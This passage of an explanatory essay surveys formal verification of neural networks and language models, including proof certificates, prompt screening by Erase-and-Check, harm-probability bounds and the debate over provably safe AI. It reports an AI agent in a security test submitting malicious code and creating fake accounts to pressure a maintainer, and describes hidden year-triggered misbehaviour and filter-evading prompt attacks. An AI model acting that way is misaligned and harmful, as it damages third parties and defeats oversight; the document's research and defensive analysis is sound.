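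The resulting benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It also includes inputs without planted counterexamples, so that developers can't assume every specification is false. It revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. However, according to the public description of the 2025 competition version, every specification in that version is false, so a developer could avoid errors there by making the tool never answer "proved".

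Passing the benchmark does not rule out other bugs.

### Allowing for rounding

One remedy is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true value always stays between them. With three digits, for example, it would store 1/3 as the range from 0.333 to 0.334. This takes extra computation and makes the bounds slightly looser. As of 2026, PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only when the tool runs on a CPU, not a GPU.

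The verifier must also allow for rounding in the deployed network. A standard formula gives an upper limit on the error of a sum, whatever the order of addition. For the three numbers in the first example, the limit is about 44,000, which covers the actual error of 2,020 but is too large to prove anything useful about the result. With ordinary weights the limit is much smaller. Jia and Rinard warn that such an analysis may not hold for Winograd convolution or for chips with lower precision, which calculate differently.

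Exact arithmetic, which stores numbers as fractions, removes rounding from the verifier. But it is slow, and Jia and Rinard point out that the result applies only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, which no deep learning library they knew of could do. An attacker could reverse the trick with ω so that a perfect verifier for real numbers correctly reports "proved" but the deployed network still breaks the specification.

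Another approach is to verify the floating-point program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* explains that standard network files don't contain enough detail for this, so researchers write the calculation as a program, usually in C. The proof holds only for that program. If a parallel processor can add the numbers in many orders, the verifier has to cover all of them.

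Designers can also restrict the network's values to multiples of a fixed step. If the step is 0.01 and no machine's error exceeds 0.001, then results of 3.1391 and 3.1409 both round to 3.14, and every machine agrees with the verifier. Jia and Rinard consider this sound, but note that researchers know less about training such networks to be robust.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A mature verifier is so large that proving it free of bugs would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). Instead, the verifier can output its proof as a certificate that a much simpler program checks. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced this method for ReLU networks and implemented it in Marabou.

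The certificate is a tree of cases. Each branching point splits a ReLU into "on" and "off", and each final case contains a list of numbers showing that no counterexample exists there. In the example network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), suppose we want to prove that y stays below 2.5 on the square. When both ReLUs are on, the certificate lists the multipliers 1, 1, 1 and 2 for these constraints:

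- 1 × (−h1 − h2 ≤ −2.5), which any counterexample must satisfy
- 1 × (h1 − x1 − x2 ≤ 0), because the first ReLU is on
- 1 × (h2 − x1 + x2 ≤ 0), because the second ReLU is on
- 2 × (x1 ≤ 1), from the edge of the square

Adding them up cancels every variable and leaves 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible, so the case contains no counterexample. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the general test. For constraints A·v ≤ b and multipliers λ, the checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, that λᵀA = 0 and that λᵀb < 0. Checking the multipliers takes only multiplication and addition, even when finding them is hard.

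The certificate can also contain lemmas about single ReLUs. For example, when the first ReLU is off, y equals h2. The second ReLU's input is at most 2, so the proof uses the lemma that its output, h2, is also at most 2. The checker confirms that the network contains this ReLU and that the bound follows. If rounding or a bug has produced a false proof, a step fails the check and the user gets a warning.

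Proof certificates can be huge, because every split adds a case to the proof and a hard problem can take more than a million splits. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) removes facts that the verifier derived but the proof does not need. Its best method made proofs 37–82% smaller and cut checking time by 30–88%, but added 7–20% to the verifier's running time.

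Verifiers also save time by analysing a simplified network, but existing certificates don't support this. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a two-part certificate. One part proves that the simplified network meets the specification, and the other proves that the simplified network covers everything the original can do.

Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's proof checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could cause errors there too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, which let its developers write the checker and prove it correct in the same language. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* calls this the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. More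 reliable checking is slower, so an earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), let users accept some parts of a proof unchecked.

Newer systems connect neural network verification to general theorem provers. *TorchLean* (2026) treats outside verifiers as untrusted and checks their bounds and certificates with a small program in the proof language Lean. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) combines proofs about a network with proofs about the machine it controls, but leaves importing the verifier's certificates to future work. The competition does not require certificates, although its organisers name requiring them as a long-term goal.

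### Errors that remain

The remedies remove different errors:

| Source of error | Outward rounding | Certificate with a verified checker |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding in the verifier | removed | removed |
| Bug in the verifier's search | remains | removed |
| Rounding in the deployed network | removed if the bounds cover its arithmetic | remains if the certificate is about real numbers |
| Different weights or software in use | remains | remains |
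| Wrong specification | remains | remains |

Even a verified checker relies on a file that describes the network. If a conversion program wrote the wrong weights into that file, the certificate may be correct for the network in the file but not apply to the one in use.

*TAO* partly addresses the problem for networks that run on someone else's computers. It accepts a result if each operation's rounding error stays within set limits, and it traces a dispute to a single operation that a judge can recheck. This can show that the provider ran the agreed network, but the user needs a separate proof that the network meets its specification.

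## Guarantees for language models, from 2020

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each token that could come next. To write a response, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) that a sound verifier that can run the model but not inspect its weights may have to try every one. There is also no formal definition of a harmful response to use as a specification.

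Nobody has proved that a widely used language model never gives a harmful response. Researchers have proved narrower results about very small transformers, programs that screen a model's prompts, and the probability of harm on a single prompt.

### Why attention is hard to bound

Nearly all language models are transformers, whose central operation is attention. For each position in the text, the network computes a score s for every token it can see, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1:

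- weight of token j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K))

The network then averages over the tokens using these weights. Straight lines fit these operations less well than they fit a ReLU, partly because raising one score lowers every other token's weight. Researchers extended CROWN's linear bounds to transformers in 2020, but the resulting bounds were loose.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of this problem exactly. Given the verifier's range for each score and fixed coefficient for each token's effect on the final result, the method finds the smallest possible weighted average of the coefficients.

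Suppose there are three tokens with coefficients 0, 1 and 5, and each e^s lies between 1 and 3. Each weight is then at least 1/7, so bounding the weights separately gives a lower limit of 0 + 1/7 + 5/7, or about 0.86, for the weighted average. The average can't be that low, because if the second and third weights were both 1/7, the first would have to be 5/7, which is above its maximum of 3/5.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi proved that the minimum always occurs with every score at one end of its range. If we sort the tokens by coefficient, the ones with the smallest coefficients are at the top of their ranges and the rest are at the bottom. That leaves four cases:

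- all low: (0 + 1 + 5)/3 = 2
- first high: (0 + 1 + 5)/5 = 1.2
- first two high: (0 + 3 + 5)/7 ≈ 1.14
- all high: (0 + 3 + 15)/9 = 2

The exact minimum is therefore 1.14. With K tokens, the verifier has to check K + 1 cases instead of 2^K. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also proved that no verifier can do better using only the coefficients and a separate range for each score. Any further improvement requires information about which combinations of scores can occur together.

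The test models had a single attention block and classified small images cut into patches, which served as tokens. On a model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, with 16 patches and pixel changes of up to 0.03, the method raised the certified share of correctly classified images from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and changes of up to 0.02, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. In synthetic tests with 32 to 128 tokens, neither this method nor an earlier softmax bound certified any cases.

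General verifiers do not scale to much larger models. The winning tool of the 2026 competition often timed out on vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. A small language model with 3 billion parameters is about 40,000 times larger.

Agarwal and colleagues propose translating a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine that researchers already know how to analyse. The translation requires the transformer's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to a chosen length. For beginnings and endings of up to two tokens each, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 6 × 10^18 combinations. The printed proof of the first step divides by the same sum twice, but removing the second division fixes the proof.

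### Shorter proofs from understanding

Another way to shorten a proof is to find out how a particular network does its task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out a network's algorithm from its weights. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to one-layer transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences, so a program can run the network on all of them and prove its exact accuracy. The researchers tried to prove a good lower limit on that accuracy with much less computation.

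They trained 151 of these networks, which all work in roughly the same way. Each gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies the numbers it attends to. These are average results for three kinds of proof:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the fact that attention averages | 34 million | 95.31% |
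| Use the rest of the mechanism too | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof reduces each sequence to simpler ones. For example, if the network answers 40 for every sequence that contains only 40, a final 30 and either 5 or 12, it must also answer 40 for the sequence 5, 40, 12, 30. The proof therefore has to consider at most 262,144 combinations of three numbers.

The third proof uses the attention pattern. A number that is 5 less than the maximum gets about 1/480 as much attention as the maximum does, so the proof can group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume their worst-case effect.

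The networks are equally accurate in all three rows, but the proved figure falls because the explanation is incomplete. One simple pattern in the matrix that sets the attention scores is about 600 times stronger than the next. The rest looks like noise, and a proof has to allow for the worst effect it could have. Ten thousand errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 100, but without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for 10,000. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

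Later work extended the approach to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that a fuller explanation of networks trained on problems from group theory gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gave a formal proof of how a ReLU layer does clock arithmetic, a step that earlier work had left unexplained.

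Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how a program could, in principle, construct one from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers with one shared set of features. The proof passes an error bound from layer to layer:

- error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

K is the layer's Lipschitz constant. If K is 3 and every layer adds 0.1, the bounds after the first four layers are 0.1, 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the bound for the whole model was too large to prove anything, although bounds for some single layers were informative.

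Much of the difficulty comes from several features acting on the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but increased the error in the crosscoder's description of the model by about 20%.

### Screening the prompt

It is much easier to prove something about a program placed in front of the model than about the model itself. One such program, Erase-and-Check (2024), relies on a filter that recognises harmful requests. Suppose an attacker tries to disguise a request the filter recognises by adding up to 20 tokens of nonsense at the end. The program checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions is the original request, so the program is certain to block the prompt whatever the attacker added.

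If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, there are many more versions to check. Removing up to three tokens from a prompt of 100 gives 166,751 versions. Each extra check also raises the chance that the filter blocks a harmless prompt.

This proof would hold for any other language model behind the filter. It does not cover a harmful request the filter fails to recognise, a request the attacker rewords, or a harmful answer to an innocent question. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi draw the same distinction for runtime monitors, which enforce explicit rules on an agent's actions much as a shield does. The guarantee covers the actions the monitor checks, but the transformer's computation remains unverified.

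### Bounding the probability of harm

To learn about the model itself, one can collect many responses to the same prompt. If none of n responses is harmful, a standard statistical method called the Clopper–Pearson interval gives this upper limit on the probability of harm:

- 1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

The confidence level is 1 − α. With 10,000 responses and 99% confidence, the limit is 1 − 0.005^(1/10,000), or about 5.3 in 10,000. If a million people sent the same prompt, about 530 of them could still get a harmful response. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 5.3 million responses with none harmful. The result would still apply only to that prompt and those settings.

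If no sampled response is harmful, the interval's lower limit is zero. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) showed how to prove a positive lower limit even when harm is too rare to appear in a sample. They treat all possible responses as a tree that starts from the prompt. Each branch adds one token and has the probability the model assigns to that token, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its path.

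Suppose a response starts with "Sure" with probability 0.01, and a harmful phrase then follows with probability 0.02. The response now counts as harmful whatever comes next, so this branch contributes 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the total probability of harm. Other branches can only add to this, so the total is at least 0.0002 even if the rest of the tree is unexplored. This lower bound is certain for whatever definition of harm the program uses.

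The program decides where to look by comparing the model's internal activity with its average activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless example responses. If this comparison is a poor guide, the limit will be lower than it could have been, but still correct.

The tree gives no comparable upper limit. The program can stop following a branch as soon as the text is harmful, but it has to follow a harmless beginning to the end because the text may still turn harmful. If every token in a 128-token response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 1.4 in a million. A thousand harmless responses of this kind would account for 0.14% of the total probability, and the other 99.86% could still be harmful.

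In one test, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, how to rob a bank. At one setting, they proved that the probability of a harmful response was at least 1.3 in a million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens, enough for about 35 responses, produced no harmful responses and gave an upper limit of 10% on that probability, at 95% confidence. The true probability could be anywhere between the two limits. For Microsoft's Phi-4 and a different prompt, the proved lower limit never exceeded about 3 in 100 trillion, which is too small to matter in practice.

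Most of the tests counted a response as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. In one case the list included Scapy, an ordinary tool for network programming, so a response that warned the user that hacking is illegal still counted as harmful because it named Scapy.

### Estimating rare behaviour without proof

Testers also learn little from sampling about inputs they don't try. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where Hilton works, wants to estimate the probability of such behaviour from a model's weights. ARC does not require a proof, so it does not have to assume the worst about everything unexplained.

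*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods for estimating how often a model produces a particular rare token on inputs from a precisely defined distribution. The models were small transformers with one to four layers. Importance sampling did best. It draws more of the inputs that tend to produce the token and gives each of them less weight in the total. This works only if a search can find such inputs, which might be hard for a model whose behavior changes only when the input indicates that the year is 2032.

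ARC's alternative is to treat quantities as independent unless there is a known reason not to. Suppose a failure needs two neurons to be active at once, and each is active on one input in a thousand. ARC would then estimate the failure rate at one in a million, without having to find an input that causes the failure. But if the same inputs activate both neurons, the true rate is one in a thousand. A proof would have to allow for that case, while ARC's estimate would be too low by a factor of a thousand until someone noticed the connection.

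In May 2026, ARC used a more elaborate version of this idea to outperform sampling on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) describe the distribution of activity in each layer by its averages, correlations and sometimes higher-order statistics. They calculate how each layer changes these statistics without running the network on any input. To reach an error of about ε on a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε².

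The theorem requires a fixed depth, polynomial functions in place of ReLUs and a sufficiently small ε, and it bounds the average error over random networks. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithms sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did, though they often took longer to run because nobody had optimised the code. The advantage was larger for rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithm sometimes estimated a probability to within 30% when the event was 100 times too rare for sampling to estimate with a similar amount of arithmetic.

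The method does not yet work on trained networks, because training can create the connections that the estimate leaves out. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, meant as test cases. Some of them find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For one with 10 parameters, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 with a handful of operations on the weights. Measuring that rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of samples. The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC also put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters but could not match sampling.

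ARC therefore hopes to start with random networks and build from there, and in 2026 it announced a public contest to improve estimates for them. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director puts the chance of achieving the group's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

### Safe exploration with human raters

Developers often train a language model on human feedback. People judge its responses, and the training program adjusts the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This is reinforcement learning, so the model may get worse before it gets better. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that training can stay within limits on harm throughout. Each round has four steps:

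1. Generate responses with the current policy, ask raters whether each is acceptable, and calculate a cautious estimate of the margin by which the policy meets each limit.
2. Change the policy's parameters slightly in many random directions, and ask raters to compare the new responses with the old ones.
3. Use the comparisons to find a direction that increases helpfulness + η × log(margin), where η is a small constant. The logarithm falls without limit as the margin approaches zero, which pushes the policy away from the boundary.
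4. Move in that direction, but by a small enough step that no margin loses more than half its value.

With high probability, every policy, including the slightly changed ones in step 2, stays within the limits. The limits apply to average harmlessness, as in a constrained MDP, so a policy can meet them and still occasionally give a terrible response.

The theorem assumes that:

- the developer starts with a policy that meets every limit with some margin
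- the raters' answers follow a known formula that links a response's hidden quality to the probability of each answer
- the developer knows how sharply the policy's behaviour can change with its parameters
- whenever the policy is close to some of the limits, a small change exists that would move it away from all of them at once

The number of human judgements grows roughly as 1/ε^8 + d^5/ε^7, where d is the number of trained parameters and ε is the allowed shortfall in helpfulness. For 3 billion parameters, d^5 is about 2 × 10^47. In their language-model test, Chen and colleagues therefore left a 3-billion-parameter model unchanged and trained only 8 added parameters, using other AI models to simulate the raters.

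In three runs, no policy broke the limit according to the estimates, and the smallest margin was 0.025. A method similar to the Lagrangian ones broke the limit in 43.5% of rounds but ended with a higher helpfulness score, 2.94 compared with 2.74. The theorem does not cover this experiment. With 1,024 responses per round, its formula allows for an error of at least 0.3 in the estimated margin at any confidence level, more than ten times the smallest margin observed.

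### Agents with real tools

When a model is trained only to write text, its developer can keep a harmful response from reaching anyone but the raters. But an agent that can run programs, send messages or use websites affects other people as soon as it acts, and a rater who reviews the action afterwards can't undo it. If its tools are connected to the internet, the agent is exploring in the real world, even if its developers regard the session as training or a test.

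In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

The theorems about safe exploration offer little help with language-model agents. Many of them assume that someone can reset the system after each episode, but nobody can undo an email sent to a stranger. Others assume that a small change in an action can change its effect only by a limited amount, but changing one character in a command can delete the wrong files. Developers can instead run the agent in an isolated copy of its environment, where its mistakes affect nobody else. Safety then depends on whether the ordinary software that isolates the agent can keep it from getting out.

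## The dispute over proof as a route to safe AI, from 2018

Isolating an agent limits the damage it can do, but doesn't show that it will behave well once someone gives it real access. Researchers have argued for years about whether a proof could show that. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the problem in an essay in February 2018. Ordinary training improves average behaviour, and a failure that happens once in ten million decisions hardly changes the average. But a system that makes 100 million decisions a day would still fail about ten times a day. A good average is not enough if a single failure can cause irreversible damage.

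Christiano worried most about "malign" failures, in which a system remains competent but pursues a goal nobody intended. Systems will also make ordinary mistakes in unfamiliar situations, but Christiano thought it neither possible nor necessary to rule out all of those. The essay discusses three ways to prevent malign failures.

In adversarial training, a second program searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe, and developers train the system on whatever it finds. The search can always miss some of these inputs. If finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, the 30th takes 34 years, and a computer a thousand times faster finds only about ten more failures in the same time. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* later tried this method on a filter meant to block text that describes injuries. People used software to help them find examples that the filter missed. Training on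 these examples roughly doubled the time people needed to find another, but they still found more.

Another approach is interpretability, which Christiano called transparency. Training makes a network competent only at things it does during training. A malign failure requires competence, so Christiano expected the parts of the network that would cause such a failure to be active during training too, when researchers could look for them.

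Christiano saw two obstacles to the remaining approach, verification. The first is that verifying large networks takes too much computation, though this might be manageable if developers trained a network to be easy to verify and the property held with a wide margin. Certified training has since confirmed this for small image classifiers. The second obstacle, that nobody knows what to verify, seemed to Christiano more likely to rule the approach out. Christiano suggested training a slow but reliable model of a trusted overseer's judgement and using it as the specification. A verifier would then have to prove that the fast system never gives an answer the slow model would classify as catastrophic. Such a proof would not protect against errors in the slow model.

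A reader objected that proving this might require querying the slow model far more often than training does. Christiano replied that it need not when the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard. A year later, Google DeepMind (2019) also listed formal verification, adversarial testing and robust training as ways to remove bugs from learned models.

### Trusting the checker instead of the AI

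Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro went much further in the subtitle of *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), where they called such systems the only path to controllable AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

The argument for proof as a route to safe AI relies on checking a proof being much easier than finding one. Suppose an AI is far more intelligent than its users, who have no reason to trust it. They can ask it for a program and a proof that the program meets their specification, then run the proof through a checker a few hundred lines long. Even a deceptive AI can't get a false theorem past a correct checker. The certificates for ReLU networks work the same way.

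Tegmark and Omohundro proposed letting a neural network learn a task, extracting what it has learned into ordinary code, and proving things about the code. They did not expect anyone to verify a giant network directly. So far, the extraction and proof are the weakest part of the plan, because researchers understand only tiny networks well enough to write such proofs.

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues gave the programme a general form in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their co-authors included Christian Szegedy, who had helped to discover adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, who had helped to create Reluplex. A guaranteed safe system, in their sense, has three parts:

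- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification in the world model

For the drone under the ceiling, the world model is the equations of motion with a limit on updrafts, and the specification forbids touching the ceiling. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted similar proofs for systems that manage power grids or design medicines. They allowed for uncertainty about the world model and for proofs that only bound the probability of harm.

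### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is a detailed reply to these proposals. Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that the most we can expect is guarantees about rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods. The dangers people fear most, such as engineered diseases, involve systems too complicated to model and initial conditions that nobody can measure completely.

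No one can yet prove that a machine that makes DNA to order will never make anything harmful, because the proof would need a model of how any DNA sequence might affect a human body, and no such model exists. It would be much easier to prove that the machine makes only sequences on an approved list, but a biologist would have to decide what goes on the list, and the proof wouldn't cover that decision.

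Defenders of formal methods answer that engineers already rely on approximate models. Bridges designed by the standard rules stand for decades, although nobody models every molecule of steel. If we wrote those rules down formally, we could at least be sure that a design follows them, and anyone could check the proof without trusting an expert who might be incompetent or corrupt. A world model can also use deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as stronger updrafts for a drone than anyone has measured.

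I find this reply convincing for bridges but less so for AI. Engineers refined their rules over a long history of collapses, and wind isn't directed at the load cases a designer forgot. A capable system that optimises for some goal, however, may find actions whose harmful effects the world model leaves out. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest for general agents with many ways to affect the world, and much weaker for controllers with few possible actions, where the existing proofs about control systems have succeeded.

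A perfect world model would not solve the separate problem of specifying harm. A safety requirement could allow an AI to raise the probability of a harmful outcome only slightly compared with doing nothing. But a verifier would still need a mathematical definition of "harmful outcome", and people disagree about what it should include. It is also unclear who should choose the acceptable risk. The best available reply is to specify particular things that must not happen instead of defining harm in general. That makes proofs possible, but each proof covers only the harms that someone has specified.

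### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some critics argue that verifying advanced AI is impossible in principle, usually with an argument that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a program S could determine, for every program, whether it will ever take some forbidden action. For any calculation P that is harmless in itself, we could build a new program that runs P and then takes the forbidden action. The new program is unsafe if and only if P finishes, so we could use S to determine, for every harmless calculation, whether it finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

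Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to AI that can carry out any computation, and concludes that no procedure can decide whether such a system has any given non-trivial alignment property. It also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a system may be safe even if a given formal framework contains no proof of its safety.

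These theorems rule out a method that gives the right answer for every program. A developer needs a proof for only one program, and can choose one that was built to be provable. People have verified compilers and operating-system kernels despite Rice's theorem. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states the limit in its title. A gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program has to reject some safe ones, just as a sound verifier sometimes answers "unknown". This could be a serious problem if the rejected programs are the useful ones, but the theorems don't show how often that would happen in practice.

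*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025) proposes avoiding undecidability by building AI from components already proved safe and requiring it to stop after finitely many steps. With a fixed time limit and a finite set of inputs, alignment becomes decidable because one could in principle run every case. This is impractical for a language model because there are far too many possible prompts.

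### The theorem that NIST announced

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced another impossibility theorem, by its senior scientist Apostol Vassilev. According to NIST, the theorem shows that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Guardrails are the rules and filters that decide which prompts an AI system accepts.

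Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a form of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The proof runs as follows:

1. Choose a large number n. For each prompt x that the policy blocks, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. There are finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
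3. Now write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first x for which a checker accepts a proof of the statement.
4. This search program consists of a fixed part and the number n. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program takes about 10,020 bits.
5. If the checker ever accepted such a proof, a program of 10,020 bits would output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. So the checker never accepts one, even though the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.

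The unprovable statements are about how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether it is harmful or gets past the guardrails. The policy already blocks every prompt in the proof, and step 3 assumes that a program can list them.

Vassilev concludes that some prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem also applies to a policy that blocks every prompt. There are still unprovable truths about how compressible the blocked prompts are, yet no prompt evades the policy. A second theorem, for prompts of limited length, uses the same kind of statement, so the same objection applies.

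Guardrails that block everything are useless, and Vassilev may well be right that no useful set of guardrails stops every attack. The better evidence for this comes from experience. Vassilev cites a study in which attacks through prompts almost always succeeded against AI agents, and gives examples of ambiguous language. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief.

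In its announcement, NIST advises organisations to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against whatever they find, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice doesn't depend on the theorem. The aim is to make a successful attack too expensive for most attackers, and Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't show them how to find one.

Narrower guarantees, like the one Erase-and-Check gives for requests its filter recognises, also remain possible.

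### How ARIA changed its programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, under Dalrymple, to put guaranteed safe AI into practice. The plan was for researchers to build tools for writing world models and proofs, train AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the results in areas where safety matters. The demonstrations were meant to help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI's output take effect only after verification.

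In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped selecting a team to do the machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose AI would probably soon have most of the skills the team was supposed to develop. Dalrymple also thought the programme would more likely than not have chosen nobody.

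In the interview, Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as the new leading candidate for a demonstration. Power grids and water systems now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires, and capable AI enables more people to carry out sophisticated attacks. Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would train their models on the programme's tools. A model can learn to pass a set of tests without solving the task, but a proof checker requires the program to be correct in every case.

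The programme's new director, Nora Ammann, set out the revised plan in May 2026. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million meant for machine learning went to the tools instead. The political half of the plan also changed, because international agreement on gatekeepers now seemed unlikely to come in time. The programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It runs until the end of 2027.

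The machine learning work became unnecessary because AI was improving so fast, which if anything supports the idea that AI can write the proofs. The retreat from gatekeepers, however, is a real concession, because a gatekeeper protects nobody from a developer who doesn't use one. The 2024 plan was meant to use proofs to make powerful AI itself safe, while the 2026 plan mostly uses AI to prove things about other systems, although it still includes controllers that contain neural networks.

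Ammann also acknowledges that as AI takes over the search for proofs and makes them easier to find, people have to rely on the specifications and assumptions behind them. They therefore need to understand and audit these. The programme is funding software to help them do so, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. A monitor could also compare observations with the world model while a system runs and warn people when the two disagree. This partly answers Dickson's objection, provided that the warning comes early enough to prevent the damage.

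### AI-written proofs about compiled code

The clearest evidence that proofs have become cheap came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) describes formal verification as too expensive for almost everyone before this.

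All the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and checking for crashes. Each test implicitly specifies that a part of the library should not crash, whatever bytes it receives. The team automatically converted the tests into formal statements, and Claude proved them for every input under 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test exhaustively.

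EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) specifies that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test calls a library. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply to compiled code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them, but they rely on mathematical models of Linux and RISC-V, a family of processors.

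A program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that testing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One bug, in the widely used library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

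Most desktop computers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. The same library compiled for x86 is a different program and needs its own proof. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a machine-checked proof that covers a complete x86 program running under Linux, probably the first published.

### Why specifications are now the bottleneck

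"Does not crash" is a convenient specification because it applies to nearly every program. It is also weak, since a decompression program that always returned an empty file would satisfy it.

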